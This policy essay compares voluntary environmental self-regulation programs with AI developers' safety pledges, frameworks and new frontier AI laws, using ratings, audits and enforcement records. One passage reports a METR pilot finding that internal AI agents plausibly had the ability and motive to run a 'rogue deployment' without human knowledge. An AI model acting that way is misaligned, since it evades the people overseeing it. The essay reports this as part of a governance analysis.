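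Vidovic and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether the gap in emissions between members' plants and other chemical plants changed when the audits began in 2005. The result can depend on whether researchers measure the gap in units or in percentages. Suppose members' plants emit 200 units each before 2005 and 160 afterwards, while other plants go from 100 to 80. Members' plants have cut twice as many units, but both groups have cut their emissions by 20%, so the audits probably made no difference.

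The real data looked similar. In a simple comparison of 935 plants, the gap in toxic air emissions between members and others narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per plant, but members' emissions fell no faster in percentage terms. Some signs of a benefit appeared in 2009 and 2010. Audits might take several years to work, though the recession could also have affected the two groups differently. A delayed benefit would be the reverse of the pattern in ISO 14001, where the early adopters did best.

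Those figures come from a preliminary draft. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no statistically discernible average effect on emissions under a variety of models.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents, which audits could have reduced even without reducing routine emissions. It found that certification had no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were at 1,136 chemical facilities over the same years.

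One possible explanation is that the audits came too late to add much. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original program, up from 13% in 1988, so auditors were often checking things every chemical company already had to do. Another possible explanation is that the auditors, like those for ISO 14001, checked whether a company had a system for setting and meeting goals, and those goals could be modest.

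The emissions study also does not show whether certification changed which companies belonged to the program. To get a clean comparison, Vidovic and colleagues left out plants that moved between the two groups. If some careless companies resigned to avoid an audit, membership would have become a better sign of good management even though the companies that stayed did not improve.

### When was joining a reliable signal?

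The programs differed in who checked on members and in what happened to those that fell behind:

| Program | Who checked | Consequence of doing little | Members compared with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Challenge | Government reviewed firms' own reports | None | No clear difference overall, but early joiners cut emissions more |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Firms assessed themselves | Expulsion possible but unused | No better, possibly worse |
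| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Outside auditors | Expulsion possible | No detectable gain from the audits |
| 33/50 | Public could follow emissions data | None | Disputed, from no effect to a large reduction |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | No clear penalty beyond the yearly audit | Better compliance, mixed evidence on pollution |

Requiring a certain level of performance before firms can join would keep out those that aren't serious better than high entry costs, which are often proposed for that purpose. Setting up an ISO 14001 system and passing the first audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, according to Potoski and Prakash, whereas a utility could join Climate Challenge with a target it chose itself. But an audit fee, like a trade association's dues, is much the same for a clean factory as for a dirty one, so it mostly deters small firms.

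Verification helps if the auditor checks something that matters. The studies of ISO 14001 and Responsible Care suggest that an audit of procedures is a fairly weak test, since a firm can have procedures without using them. Such an audit probably improves legal compliance more than it reduces pollution, because a missing permit or late report is itself a violation, while a firm can follow every procedure and still emit as much as before.

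Published results let outsiders do some of the checking. The Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track program went further than ISO 14001 by requiring members to measure specific results and publish a report every year, as well as have a management system. The agency could remove a facility that made no progress. It considered the program very successful, although it was judging its own work.

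The most direct evidence supports expulsion and comes from Lenox and Nash's comparison of trade associations. Without the threat of expulsion, an audit may reveal a problem that nobody has to fix.

None of these studies varied one condition while holding the others constant, so we can't say how much each contributes. The early joiners in Climate Challenge seem to have reduced their emissions more than other utilities despite facing no entry fee, outside audit or threat of expulsion, which suggests that not all four conditions are necessary. But they were well-known companies that depended heavily on regulators, in states whose politicians favoured stricter laws, so they had reason to expect that somebody would notice if they did nothing.

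## Do AI developers show the same selection pattern?

The Seoul commitments do not seem to have attracted the worse AI developers the way Responsible Care attracted the dirtier chemical firms. On average, signatories score better on safety than the few rated companies that did not sign, but nearly all of that advantage comes from three companies that had their own frameworks before the summit. Some signs of the pattern seen in environmental programs do appear after signing. The two rated signatories that never published a framework score badly, and companies that joined an earlier American pledge late did less to keep it than early joiners.

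Most of the averages, correlations and odds below are new calculations from framework dates and the raters' published scores, and the rest come from named studies. The new calculations involve so few companies that one or two can change the result.

### Did the worse companies sign?

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers seven signatories and two companies that didn't sign, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, the signatories averaged 1.45 and the other two averaged 0.67. If AI followed the Responsible Care pattern, the signatories would have scored lower.

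This test is partly circular because the index gives companies credit for joining safety programs. One of its six domains grades safety frameworks, which signatories had promised to publish. Another, information sharing, counts adherence to the Seoul commitments, signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and reporting to a voluntary G7 scheme. A company that joined every program would score higher even if it were no more careful than the others.

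We can remove most of the circularity by dropping those two domains and converting the letter grades for the other four into numbers on the institute's scale. Separating out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also helps, since their frameworks predate the pledge. That leaves Meta, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral as the other signatories.

| Average score | All seven signatories | The four other signatories | DeepSeek and Alibaba |
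|---|---|---|---|
| All six domains | 1.45 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Without frameworks and information sharing | 1.06 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Current harms only | 1.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Without the three early publishers, the signatories' advantage almost disappears. It reverses in the current harms domain, which includes safety benchmark results, user privacy, serious incidents and military work, and comes closest to measuring what companies' products do. But a difference between groups of four and two companies is weak evidence of adverse selection, especially when xAI and Mistral both got an F and Z.ai did as well as Alibaba.

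The overall gap could also easily be chance. DeepSeek and Alibaba rank eighth and sixth of the nine companies, so their ranks add up to 14. Two companies picked at random would have a total of 14 or more one time in six (6 of the 36 possible pairs).

Both non-signers are Chinese, so comparing signers with non-signers mixes the effect of signing with that of nationality. The best way to separate the two is to compare Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed and scored 0.88, with Alibaba, a Chinese company that didn't sign and scored 0.87. An outsider who knew that Z.ai had signed could have inferred almost nothing about how its grade would compare with Alibaba's.

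A second index shows a similar pattern. The July 2025 scores from AI Lab Watch (2025) have no category for joining a pledge. Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, and xAI and Microsoft 3% each. DeepSeek, the only non-signer, came last with 1%. xAI and Microsoft, though signatories, scored much closer to DeepSeek than to the leaders.

### Which signatories failed to publish

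Of the signatories in the institute's index, only Mistral and Z.ai have not published a framework. Their scores average 0.6, compared with 1.8 for the five that have. Excluding the two circular domains, which give companies credit for publishing a framework, lowers the averages to 0.2 and 1.4, so that credit does not explain the whole gap.

This fits the suspicion that weaker companies sign and then do little. But the index covers only two of the eight signatories that have no framework for severe risks. Two companies picked at random from the seven would do as badly as Mistral and Z.ai about 10% of the time (2 of 21 pairs). xAI is also an exception, since it has published a framework but scores lower overall than Z.ai. In the current harms domain, Z.ai also outscores Meta.

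Signatories that haven't published a framework are also much easier to identify than the members who fell behind in Responsible Care's early years, when only a consultant knew who they were. METR names these signatories on a public page. They may benefit somewhat from having signed, but anyone who checks can see that they haven't done the main thing they promised.

### Are later frameworks thinner?

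SaferAI's scores are more useful here because SaferAI rated all twelve published frameworks and did not count anything else the companies do. The three early publishers average 29%, and the nine that published after the summit average 16%.

The three early publishers ranked first, second and fifth among the twelve companies, so their ranks add up to 8. Only 4 of the 220 possible groups of three companies would have a total of 8 or less. If timing were unrelated to quality, the early group would do this well less than 2% of the time.

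Beyond that split, timing has little relation to score. METR's list of frameworks seems to be in order of publication, since every known date fits. Assuming it is, we can calculate a rank correlation, which would be 1 if every framework outscored all the later ones and 0 if timing and score were unrelated. It is 0.48 for all twelve frameworks and −0.13 for the nine published after the summit, so among those nine, the later ones scored very slightly higher, if anything.

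The main reason is that Magic and Naver come right after the early publishers on the list but score only 11% and 10%. If we leave them out too, the correlation for the remaining seven companies rises to 0.58. The correlation depends too much on these two companies to support a general rule about punctuality.

Using only the six companies with exact dates would be even more misleading. Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the correlation between early publication and a high score is 0.94, which is nearly perfect. But these are all prominent American developers, and the six missing companies include most of those that break the pattern. G42 published around the deadline and came third, while Magic and Naver probably published before it and came near the bottom. xAI's date is uncertain, but the correlations are the same whether we use its February draft or its August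 final version, because the only company it could swap places with is NVIDIA, which has the same score.

METR's count of common elements gives some support to the split between early and later frameworks. The three early frameworks have all nine elements, and the others have 6.9 on average. However, METR first described these elements in August 2024, when it had three policies to compare, presumably those of the three early publishers. If so, their frameworks would match the list almost automatically, because it was based on them. Three later frameworks, from Meta, G42 and Microsoft, also have all nine elements, which is more informative.

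The early publishers have also had more chances to revise. SaferAI scored the fourth version of Anthropic's policy. METR's list shows a later update only for the three early publishers and xAI, so the scores often compare one company's revised text with another's first version. Scoring everyone's first version would be fairer. Revision doesn't always make a framework more detailed, though. xAI, for example, dropped the thresholds that its draft had included.

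The remaining difference is between companies that wrote a framework before any pledge required one and companies that wrote one afterwards. The Climate Challenge program showed a similar pattern, in that only the utilities that joined at the start cut their emissions more than utilities that never joined. In both cases, the companies that moved first may simply have already intended to do more.

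### Later joiners of the White House commitments

The best evidence on late joiners comes from another pledge, the eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments resembled the later Seoul pledge but covered more everyday matters. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the September group, includes commitments to restrict access to model weights to staff who need it and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses.

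Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well all 16 companies had kept these promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on their wording. For instance, they divided one commitment into separate questions about whether a company had its own staff attack its models, whether it had outside experts do so, and whether these attacks covered all the listed risks. They gave a company 1 point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met and 0 otherwise, and did not count leaks or press reports as evidence.

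Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, using evidence published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

| Joined | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, NVIDIA 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
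| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

The study's text gives lower totals for Palantir and Scale AI than its detailed table does. The figures above come from the table, which matches the reported averages.

The gap between the first two groups is probably not due to chance. If we split those 15 companies at random into groups of seven and eight, the first group would do this well less than 1% of the time. The September group had slightly less time to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit better with how the first group already did business.

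Companies got credit for labelling AI-generated images and sound even if they had no models that made any, which could skew the comparison. Nearly every company has full marks on the four labelling indicators. Without them, the averages fall to 64% and 37%, so the gap widens a little.

The gap between the July and September groups also depends on the task. On public reporting, such as describing a model's abilities and limits, the July group averages 75% and the September group 61%. On attacking their own models to find dangers, the averages are 57% and 21%. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps market them. The wider gap on testing is what we would expect if some of the later joiners had adopted the pledge symbolically.

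However, signing late probably isn't what set these companies apart. The six highest scorers all signed in July 2023 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers. Inflection is the only company that signed that early without belonging to the forum, and its score of 37% is below the average for the companies that signed in September. With only one such company, we can't properly separate the two factors, but being a leading developer seems to matter more than signing early.

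Several later joiners also had a different kind of business. Wang and colleagues point out that some commitments, such as protecting model weights, made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. A software company may have scored badly because the pledge covered things it doesn't do. The scores also can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that does a lot but discloses little, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

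The Seoul pledge also had late joiners, and they have done slightly worse. Two of the four companies named in February 2025 have published frameworks, compared with ten of the original sixteen. Those two, NVIDIA and Magic, average 13.5% on SaferAI's scale, while the seven original signatories that published after the summit average 16.4%. With so few companies, a three-point difference is far too small to support a conclusion.

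### What the White House scores add about Seoul

These scores also allow a better test of who signed in Seoul, because they cover more non-signatories, none of them Chinese. Ten of the 16 companies in the study are Seoul signatories, and they average 63%. The other six (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) average 37%. Without the three early publishers, the signatories still average 56%.

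This is stronger evidence against adverse selection than the Future of Life Institute's index provides, since none of the 30 indicators covers the Seoul pledge. It still doesn't show that better companies chose to sign. Most of the six non-signatories are not known for training frontier models, so the British and South Korean governments may never have asked them to sign.

The scores also help examine who published, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence about six weeks before the Paris deadline. Apart from the early publishers, seven companies appear in both pledges. The five that have published a framework (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere) average 60%, and the two that haven't, IBM and Inflection, average 45%. This gap is consistent with weaker signatories holding back, but IBM scored 53%, higher than both NVIDIA and Cohere.

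Companies that did more to meet the White House commitments tend to have better frameworks. Eight companies have both a White House score and a SaferAI score, and the rank correlation between them is 0.86. Cohere and NVIDIA come last on both. A thin framework is therefore some evidence that a company has published little about its safety work in general. It is much weaker evidence of what happens inside the company, because both scores depend entirely on documents that companies chose to release.

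### The missing measure

Companies score higher on all of these tests when they disclose what they do. King and Lenox could avoid this problem because the Toxic Release Inventory measured pollution directly. Any plant with at least ten full-time employees had to report if it made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000. The database included over 95% of the chemical industry's production. Reporting began before Responsible Care did, so researchers could see what members were like before the program started.

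There is no comparable public record of how much danger each AI developer's models created in early 2024, before the companies signed. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" because outsiders lack the data.

Even with a measure of danger, researchers would have to separate how dangerous a company's models are from how careful the company is with models of that kind. King and Lenox did this by comparing each plant with others of the same size and sector. Suppose testers send 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons to one model from each of two companies, Birch and Cedar. Birch's model can give useful answers to 800 of them, but filters stop all but 60. Cedar's weaker model can answer only 40, but it has no filters, so all 40 get through.

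Birch's model gives more dangerous help in total. But suppose other companies with models as capable as Birch's typically let 100 dangerous answers through, and those with models like Cedar's let through 10. Birch is then doing better than expected and Cedar worse, which makes Birch, in King and Lenox's terms, like a clean plant in a dirty sector.

Frontier developers are almost by definition in AI's equivalent of a polluting sector. The Seoul commitments apply to the most capable models, and the governments sought out companies that make them. In that limited sense, these developers resemble the members of Responsible Care, who were more likely to work in polluting parts of the chemical industry. As with the 33/50 program, this kind of selection is harmless and even desirable.

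Anthropic shows why the distinction matters. According to the Future of Life Institute, its Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human help. An inventory of dangerous capabilities alone would put Anthropic among the heaviest polluters. The institute's reviewers give it the highest grade of any company, which suggests they think it manages the danger better than its rivals. They could be wrong, and researchers have no equivalent of the emissions data to check their grades against.

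METR's *Progress Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring danger itself. It describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which found that AI agents used inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. But all four companies had signed safety commitments and published frameworks, so the results can't show how adopters differ from other developers.

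The other is an independent tracker of how leading models behave when they act as agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between models, with open-weight models doing worst. Because the tracker doesn't depend on whether a company has a framework, it is much more suitable for testing selection. But Mistral and DeepSeek release their models' weights, so a bad result for them could come from that choice and have little to do with staying out of a pledge or failing to publish. The measurements also start in 2026, so we can't use them to establish what companies were like when they decided whether to sign in 2024.

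### Other explanations for the pattern

Several ordinary differences between companies could produce the same results without any of them joining to hide poor performance.

Company size alone doesn't explain the differences very well, even though large companies can afford more safety staff and lawyers. Apple came last in the White House study, NVIDIA has a thin framework, and IBM and Samsung have none for severe risks. SaferAI ranks the smaller G42 third, although it helped write G42's framework. King and Lenox could hold size constant because they had about 1,500 firms. With twelve frameworks, there would be hardly any data to test even two or three explanations in a statistical model.

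Closeness to the frontier fits the evidence better. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly for their highly capable models. The five with frameworks average 25% on SaferAI's scale, compared with 15% for the other seven publishers. Companies with less dangerous models have less reason to write detailed rules for them, so a thin framework from Naver or Cohere might reflect low risk more than low effort. This could also explain why some signatories didn't publish a framework, though it's a weak explanation for Mistral, given what it claims for its latest model.

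Selection in the usual sense is hard to assess when governments invite the participants, because adverse selection can't explain the absence of companies that nobody asked to join. The Environmental Protection Agency also invited companies to join its 33/50 program, but researchers knew which ones it had invited and could compare those that accepted with those that refused. For Seoul, there is no public list of companies that refused.

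A company's home country helps explain which companies signed, as the comparison with Chinese developers shows, but explains little about how thorough the frameworks are. Among the nine later publishers, the six American companies average 17% and the other three average 14%.

Pressure from staff may have mattered more. A company that wants to keep valuable researchers who worry about catastrophic risks has a reason to publish a framework early, whatever governments ask for. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on governance and accountability, partly by how safely employees can raise concerns. Among the five framework publishers it rates, earlier publishers have higher grades: Anthropic has a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. This is consistent with staff pressure leading to early frameworks, but the companies' overall grades fall in the same order, so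 nearly any explanation in which higher-rated companies publish earlier would fit equally well.

### Does the comparison with environmental programs hold?

In discussing AI pledges, Wang and colleagues draw on work on environmental programs by the environmental policy scholars J. Alberto Aragón-Correa and David Vogel, who point out that voluntary measures often have no way of monitoring whether companies follow them. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking serious action when it has changed nothing. This is close to what King and Lenox mean by symbolic adoption, though Wang and colleagues don't test whether worse companies were more likely to join.

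The idea that membership works like insurance may also apply to AI developers. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A voluntary practice that becomes common and has expert support can therefore become the standard for reasonable care. After an accident, a developer could then point to its framework, just as a chemical firm could point to Responsible Care.

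This would give careless companies a motive to publish something that looks like everyone else's framework. But the protection might be weaker than it was for chemical firms. If a developer wrote down a specific threshold and ignored it, its opponents in a lawsuit could use that as their best evidence. A company that publishes for legal protection therefore has reason to prefer a vague framework to either a detailed one or none. That might help explain why frameworks are thin, without implying that worse companies are more likely to publish them.

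The comparison with Responsible Care is weakest on whether careless companies can hide among other members. Every firm in Responsible Care adopted the same codes. King and Lenox argue that a common standard can act as a smoke screen by making companies look alike, and that companies would reveal more about themselves if each responded in its own way. The Seoul commitments work like a common standard, because Mistral and Anthropic signed the same text. But each company writes its own framework, so anyone can read that Magic will stop development at a particular test score while Cohere names no such limit. A careless developer would therefore get more cover by signing the commitments without publishing a framework.

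AI developers also have more than their reputation to protect. King and Lenox stress that the chemical industry organised itself to save its reputation, and that pollution hurt its members only so far as it hurt that reputation. A chemical association could therefore help its members by changing public opinion, even if emissions stayed the same. Fishermen who overfish, by contrast, lose their own catch. AI developers share a reputation too, but a severe enough catastrophe would also harm the companies and their employees. That should make them care more about the underlying problem than chemical firms did.

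Developers are still tempted to free ride, however. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026 as a collective action problem. A company that slows down bears the full loss of ground to its rivals but gets only part of the benefit. Chemical firms faced a milder version of this problem, because cutting emissions cost money but rarely meant giving up the lead in a race that managers thought might decide the industry's future. So even developers that care a great deal about safety may weaken their promises, and the environmental studies might miss this kind of failure because they mostly looked for careless firms.

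King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but don't belong to the industry. They mention the American film industry, whose trade association leaves age ratings to an independent board. Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete much more intensely. The nuclear industry's inspection scheme also had a federal regulator behind it. METR has become much better informed than most outsiders, at least about Anthropic, and it can publish what it finds, but it can't order a developer to stop.

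## Do legal requirements bring in the companies that held back?

Legal requirements have so far mostly failed to bring in the companies that held back. American state laws require a published framework only from companies with very large models and large revenues, and nearly all of those companies already had one. European law probably applies to Mistral, the most important signatory without a framework, but Mistral can comply without publishing the full document. The laws have had more effect on companies that had already published, because California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework.

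### What each law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

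These companies must write, publish and follow a framework. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company with a large enough model but less revenue doesn't need a framework, though it must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents.

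SB 53 lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and the use of outside assessors. But the law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each one. A company must explain how it defines its thresholds but can set them almost anywhere. It can also rewrite its framework as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days, so the new version can apparently apply for a month before outsiders see it.

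The law is stricter than some voluntary frameworks in one respect. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if the model only gives out information that people could get from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives them too.

| Law | In force | Who needs a framework | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
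| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developers above the same revenue threshold | New state office that can write rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers, on the model of the other two laws | Yearly independent audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
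| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), most of the changes brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence, and from $30 million to $3 million after that. The biggest remaining difference from California's law may be the new office in New York's Department of Financial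 Services, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office can write rules, so it might eventually require more specific frameworks without a new law.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first law in the country to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

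The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but it doesn't mention a safety framework. The requirement to have one comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

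The European fines are far larger than California's. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million, while California would have to prove several hundred separate violations to collect as much.

### Which of the missing companies do the laws cover?

Eight signatories have no framework for severe risks, and three well-known Chinese developers never signed in Seoul. Most of these 11 companies don't disclose how much computing power they use, and some don't disclose revenue, so the table gives the most likely answer for each.

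| Company | American state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Unclear on both revenue and computing power | Probably covered, and it signed the code |
| IBM | Enough revenue, but its models are probably too small | Signed the code, but its models are probably too small |
| Samsung | Enough revenue, but its models are probably too small | Probably not |
| Z.ai | Probably too little revenue | Possibly, for its largest models |
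| MiniMax | Probably too little revenue | Possibly, for its largest models |
| 01.AI | Probably not | Probably not |
| Inflection | Probably not | Probably not |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Probably not | Probably not |
| DeepSeek | Probably too little revenue | Possibly, for its largest models |
| Alibaba | Enough revenue, but computing power unclear | Possibly, for its largest models |
| Moonshot | Probably too little revenue | Possibly, for its largest models |

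The laws' computing thresholds exclude more of these companies than one might expect. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as six times the number of parameters it uses for each word (or piece of a word) times the number of words in its training data. Many recent models have a trillion parameters but use only a small share of them at a time. One that uses 50 billion and trains on 30 trillion words would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion), which is just under the European threshold and less than a tenth of California's. A developer that trains efficiently can therefore get close to the frontier without being required by California to have a framework.

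Alibaba seems the most likely of the eleven to come under the state laws, since it easily meets the revenue test and would need only a large enough training run. Mistral and some of the Chinese start-ups are growing fast, and the test uses the previous year's revenue, so the laws could cover more companies in 2027. Even then, California might struggle to enforce its law against a company in Beijing that has no office in the state and puts its weights online for anyone to download.

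The gap is largely deliberate. In the preamble to SB 53, the legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but said their reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. Nine American developers already had voluntary frameworks, so the law probably doesn't cover any company that lacked one. Brookings also states that no existing model meets the computing threshold, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI and Anthropic both publishing frameworks to comply with the law.

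The thresholds may change. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies the law should cover as still an open question. Lowering the revenue threshold alone would bring in few of the eleven, because most of them would still fall below the computing power threshold.

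### Who signed the European code?

In August 2025, the European Commission published a list of the companies that had signed the code. It included eight of the twenty Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta had published a voluntary framework six months earlier, so it evidently didn't object to frameworks in general. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the act required. xAI objected to other parts of the code, especially on copyright, but accepted the chapter on severe risks. A company that wanted only the reputational benefit would more likely have rejected that chapter and accepted the rest, because that chapter is the most demanding part for a frontier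 developer.

Mistral, by contrast, signed the whole code without having published a framework. It has now promised one twice, first to the public in Seoul and then to a regulator by signing the code. Signatories must give the AI Office their full framework, but they have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a detailed framework without publishing it. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Mistral in June 2026, ten months after the European duties began.

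A confidential framework is still useful because the AI Office can compare it with what the company does, and has much more power than a journalist or a rival to demand an explanation. But customers and researchers can't criticise a threshold they haven't seen. European officials may have received frameworks from the companies that held back, though outsiders can't tell whether they have.

### Are the legal documents more specific?

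Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks, one voluntary and one written for regulators. The legal documents cover more subjects and procedures than some of the voluntary ones, but their promises don't seem much firmer.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said it would use this document to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage or loss of control. It grades models' capabilities in tiers and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic had been doing much of this for years.

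In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models became more capable or competition grew. Two months later it openly withdrew its promise to pause, publishing the new text and its reasons. SB 53 didn't prevent this because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and a law that holds companies to their own frameworks covers only the promises they choose to put in the legally required one.

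OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, is the company's legal framework in California, but in Europe it is only the public summary of a longer document. It covers the four risks the European code requires companies to assess: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so the code seems to have led it to cover a version of that risk again.

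Manipulation came back with little detail, though. OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory, defines no tiers, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory too. The thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons are more concrete. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat, measured against the same 2021 baseline as in the voluntary framework.

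The legal document is weaker on stopping development because it omits the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt development of a "Critical" model. In it, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and says it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI also uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it "may" ask outside experts for advice.

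OpenAI's procedural commitments are firmer. It will assess its framework at least once a year, publish material changes with reasons within 30 days, take those changes to a board committee, and decide every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. A regulator can easily check these commitments, but like the ISO 14001 requirements, they concern procedures and not results.

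Companies have an obvious reason to write this way, because the attorney general can enforce a specific threshold under SB 53. A lawyer would therefore want the legal document to contain the minimum and the voluntary one to contain anything more ambitious. This split may be better than making every published promise enforceable, which could lead companies to drop the ambitious ones. But readers now have to work out which of the two documents a company is bound by.

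SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If Anthropic claimed to be following its Responsible Scaling Policy when it knew it wasn't, the state could presumably act on that claim, even though the policy is voluntary.

Regulation seems to have prompted companies to write more. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the institute said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. All five companies had published frameworks before the laws applied.

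### Has anyone enforced the laws?

The best-documented accusations under SB 53 concern OpenAI. The first came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog, objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In September it accused OpenAI of at least three more violations, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026). No fines under the law are publicly known so far.

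The September accusation is that OpenAI didn't publish assessments under its new legal framework. Since May, it had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without giving any of them a risk tier. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, in which it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. That framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the legal framework an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations.

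OpenAI can reasonably defend not publishing a tier for each model. Its framework doesn't explicitly promise to do so, and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" gives it wide discretion. For cyberattacks, the missing tier also matters little, because the third tier's description closely resembles the "Critical" rating that OpenAI did publish.

Loss of control is harder to explain. According to the framework, OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of this risk. SB 53 requires a company to summarise such assessments and their results when it releases a model. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary, unless it made no assessment, in which case it apparently departed from its framework. OpenAI could answer that its published tests of related abilities, such as AI self-improvement, were enough. A court would have to decide, and only the attorney general can bring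 the case.

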